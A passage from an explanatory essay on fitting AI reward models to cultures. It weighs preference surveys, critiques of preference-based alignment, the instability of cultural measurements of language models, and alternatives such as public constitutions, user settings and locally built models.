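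Preference surveys are unlikely to reveal this danger. OpenAI notes that its participants judged individual responses, without necessarily considering wider risks such as targeted political persuasion. A person can reasonably approve of a reply that suits their values and still object to a system that tells everyone what they want to hear. Steering toward individual users makes the problem worse, because the detailed personal profiles that reduce stereotyping also improve targeting.

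### Preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by most of this research, that aligning an AI system means satisfying people's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, and that these preferences change over time. Some options also can't be ranked on a single scale. The woman in the example may see a duty to her father and a duty to herself and have no common measure for comparing them, but a reward model will still give her two options different scores.

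Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that annotators who mark the more helpful of two responses are judging how well each one does the job of an assistant, rather than which one they would want in their own lives. They would make this explicit by training assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would help the woman understand her choices without pretending to know which is best. The people affected would negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system, so a tutor and a medical adviser could follow different ones.

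This is a strong objection to treating a country's average preference as the right answer, but it doesn't rule out reward models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a model can learn a standard using annotators' choices as evidence. In practice, developers would ask annotators which reply would better help someone in this situation, and why, instead of which one they like. CoVal is a step in this direction. In a follow-up study, scores based on its written criteria predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's combined ranking of each pair about 75% of the time.

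Culture would still matter, because people may disagree about what good help is. An adviser who refuses to recommend anything seems respectful in some places and evasive in others. Negotiation may not settle such disagreements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that little is lost if each party runs its own AI system, as long as the system has little effect on outsiders. Their position therefore allows local assistants, provided that people have agreed on standards for any effects on others.

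### Are the measurements stable enough?

Developers can't reliably steer a model toward a culture if their measurements change with how a question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five leading language models. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an answer in words instead of a number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

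They also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o showed preferences when it had to choose between people from two countries, but it answered "no preference" for every pair when that option was available. EVALUESTEER also forces a choice.

Asking the models to answer as people from a given country did not bring their answers close to real opinion there. With a standard prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was about six times the average distance between two countries. With an optimised prompt, it was still almost twice the average distance between two countries. Part of this gap probably comes from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which are rarely extreme.

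*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. For 42% of model-question pairs, the noise from rewording and random sampling was larger than the signal.

The "signal" in that calculation is how much the models differ from one another. If they all lean the same way on a question, the signal is small and the measurement counts as unreliable, even though the shared lean may be real. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in the self-expression half. The general direction of the lean is therefore fairly certain, but a model's exact position is not, so appearing slightly closer to Mexico is a poor reason to choose one reward model over another.

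The problem may be smaller for judgements about concrete cases. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, but their decisions in realistic scenarios by only 2.5%. A reward model's choice between two replies is more like the scenarios than the questionnaire. Khan and colleagues don't consider cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results. For a steered reward model, this would mean repeating the test with several wordings and ignoring any improvement smaller than the variation in scores between wordings.

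### The alternatives

| Approach | Who decides | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model fitted to a culture | Whoever chooses the annotators or norms | Can treat users as typical of their country |
| One public set of principles | The developer, after consulting the public | Tends to leave out what people disagree about |
| Personal settings | The user | Needs information about the user, and still needs a default |
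| Locally built model | A national institution or company | Expensive, and open to state control |

The best argument for a single set of principles is that people can read it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the opaque choices of annotators. But people agree most easily on principles that resolve few disputes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic drew up a constitution from statements by members of the public. Anthropic left out two statements, one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that favoured individual liberty over collective welfare, because neither had support across the opinion groups. Cultures often disagree about this choice, and the finished constitution gave no guidance on which side an assistant should take.

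Consultation also leaves the final decision with the company. After its 19-country study, OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected their views, and it acknowledges that a largely automated process may lack legitimacy. It also suggests defining several defaults based on different value systems in future work, which would again raise the question of who gets which default.

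Personal settings let users decide for themselves. OpenAI argues that training models to follow or refuse instructions based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A user who writes that family comes first gives a reward model an explicit value, which is the kind judges handle well. But many users will never state their values, so the default still matters.

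*Apertus* (2025) describes an open model developed in Switzerland. Its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter, which an LLM judge applies to responses on controversial topics, while ordinary requests are handled in separate training. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, agreement with every principle was high. The sample was small, and the survey did not test whether people who agreed with the principles would also agree with the judge's decisions. But the charter is public, so Swiss citizens who dislike it can identify what they object to. Many countries could write a charter for someone else's model, though few could also develop a frontier model of their own.

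A developer could also combine these approaches. For the woman asking about her father, common limits would rule out advice to neglect or abandon him, and the default reply would set out the reasonable options. Her stated values would then determine which option the assistant develops. Her country would still matter for practical facts, such as what care costs, what the law requires of adult children, and what her relatives are likely to expect. A reward model needs cultural knowledge to check those facts, but it doesn't need to score replies by the majority's preference. Fitting it to a country's preferences makes most sense when a reply has to take one form, as with tone, and the user hasn't indicated which they prefer.
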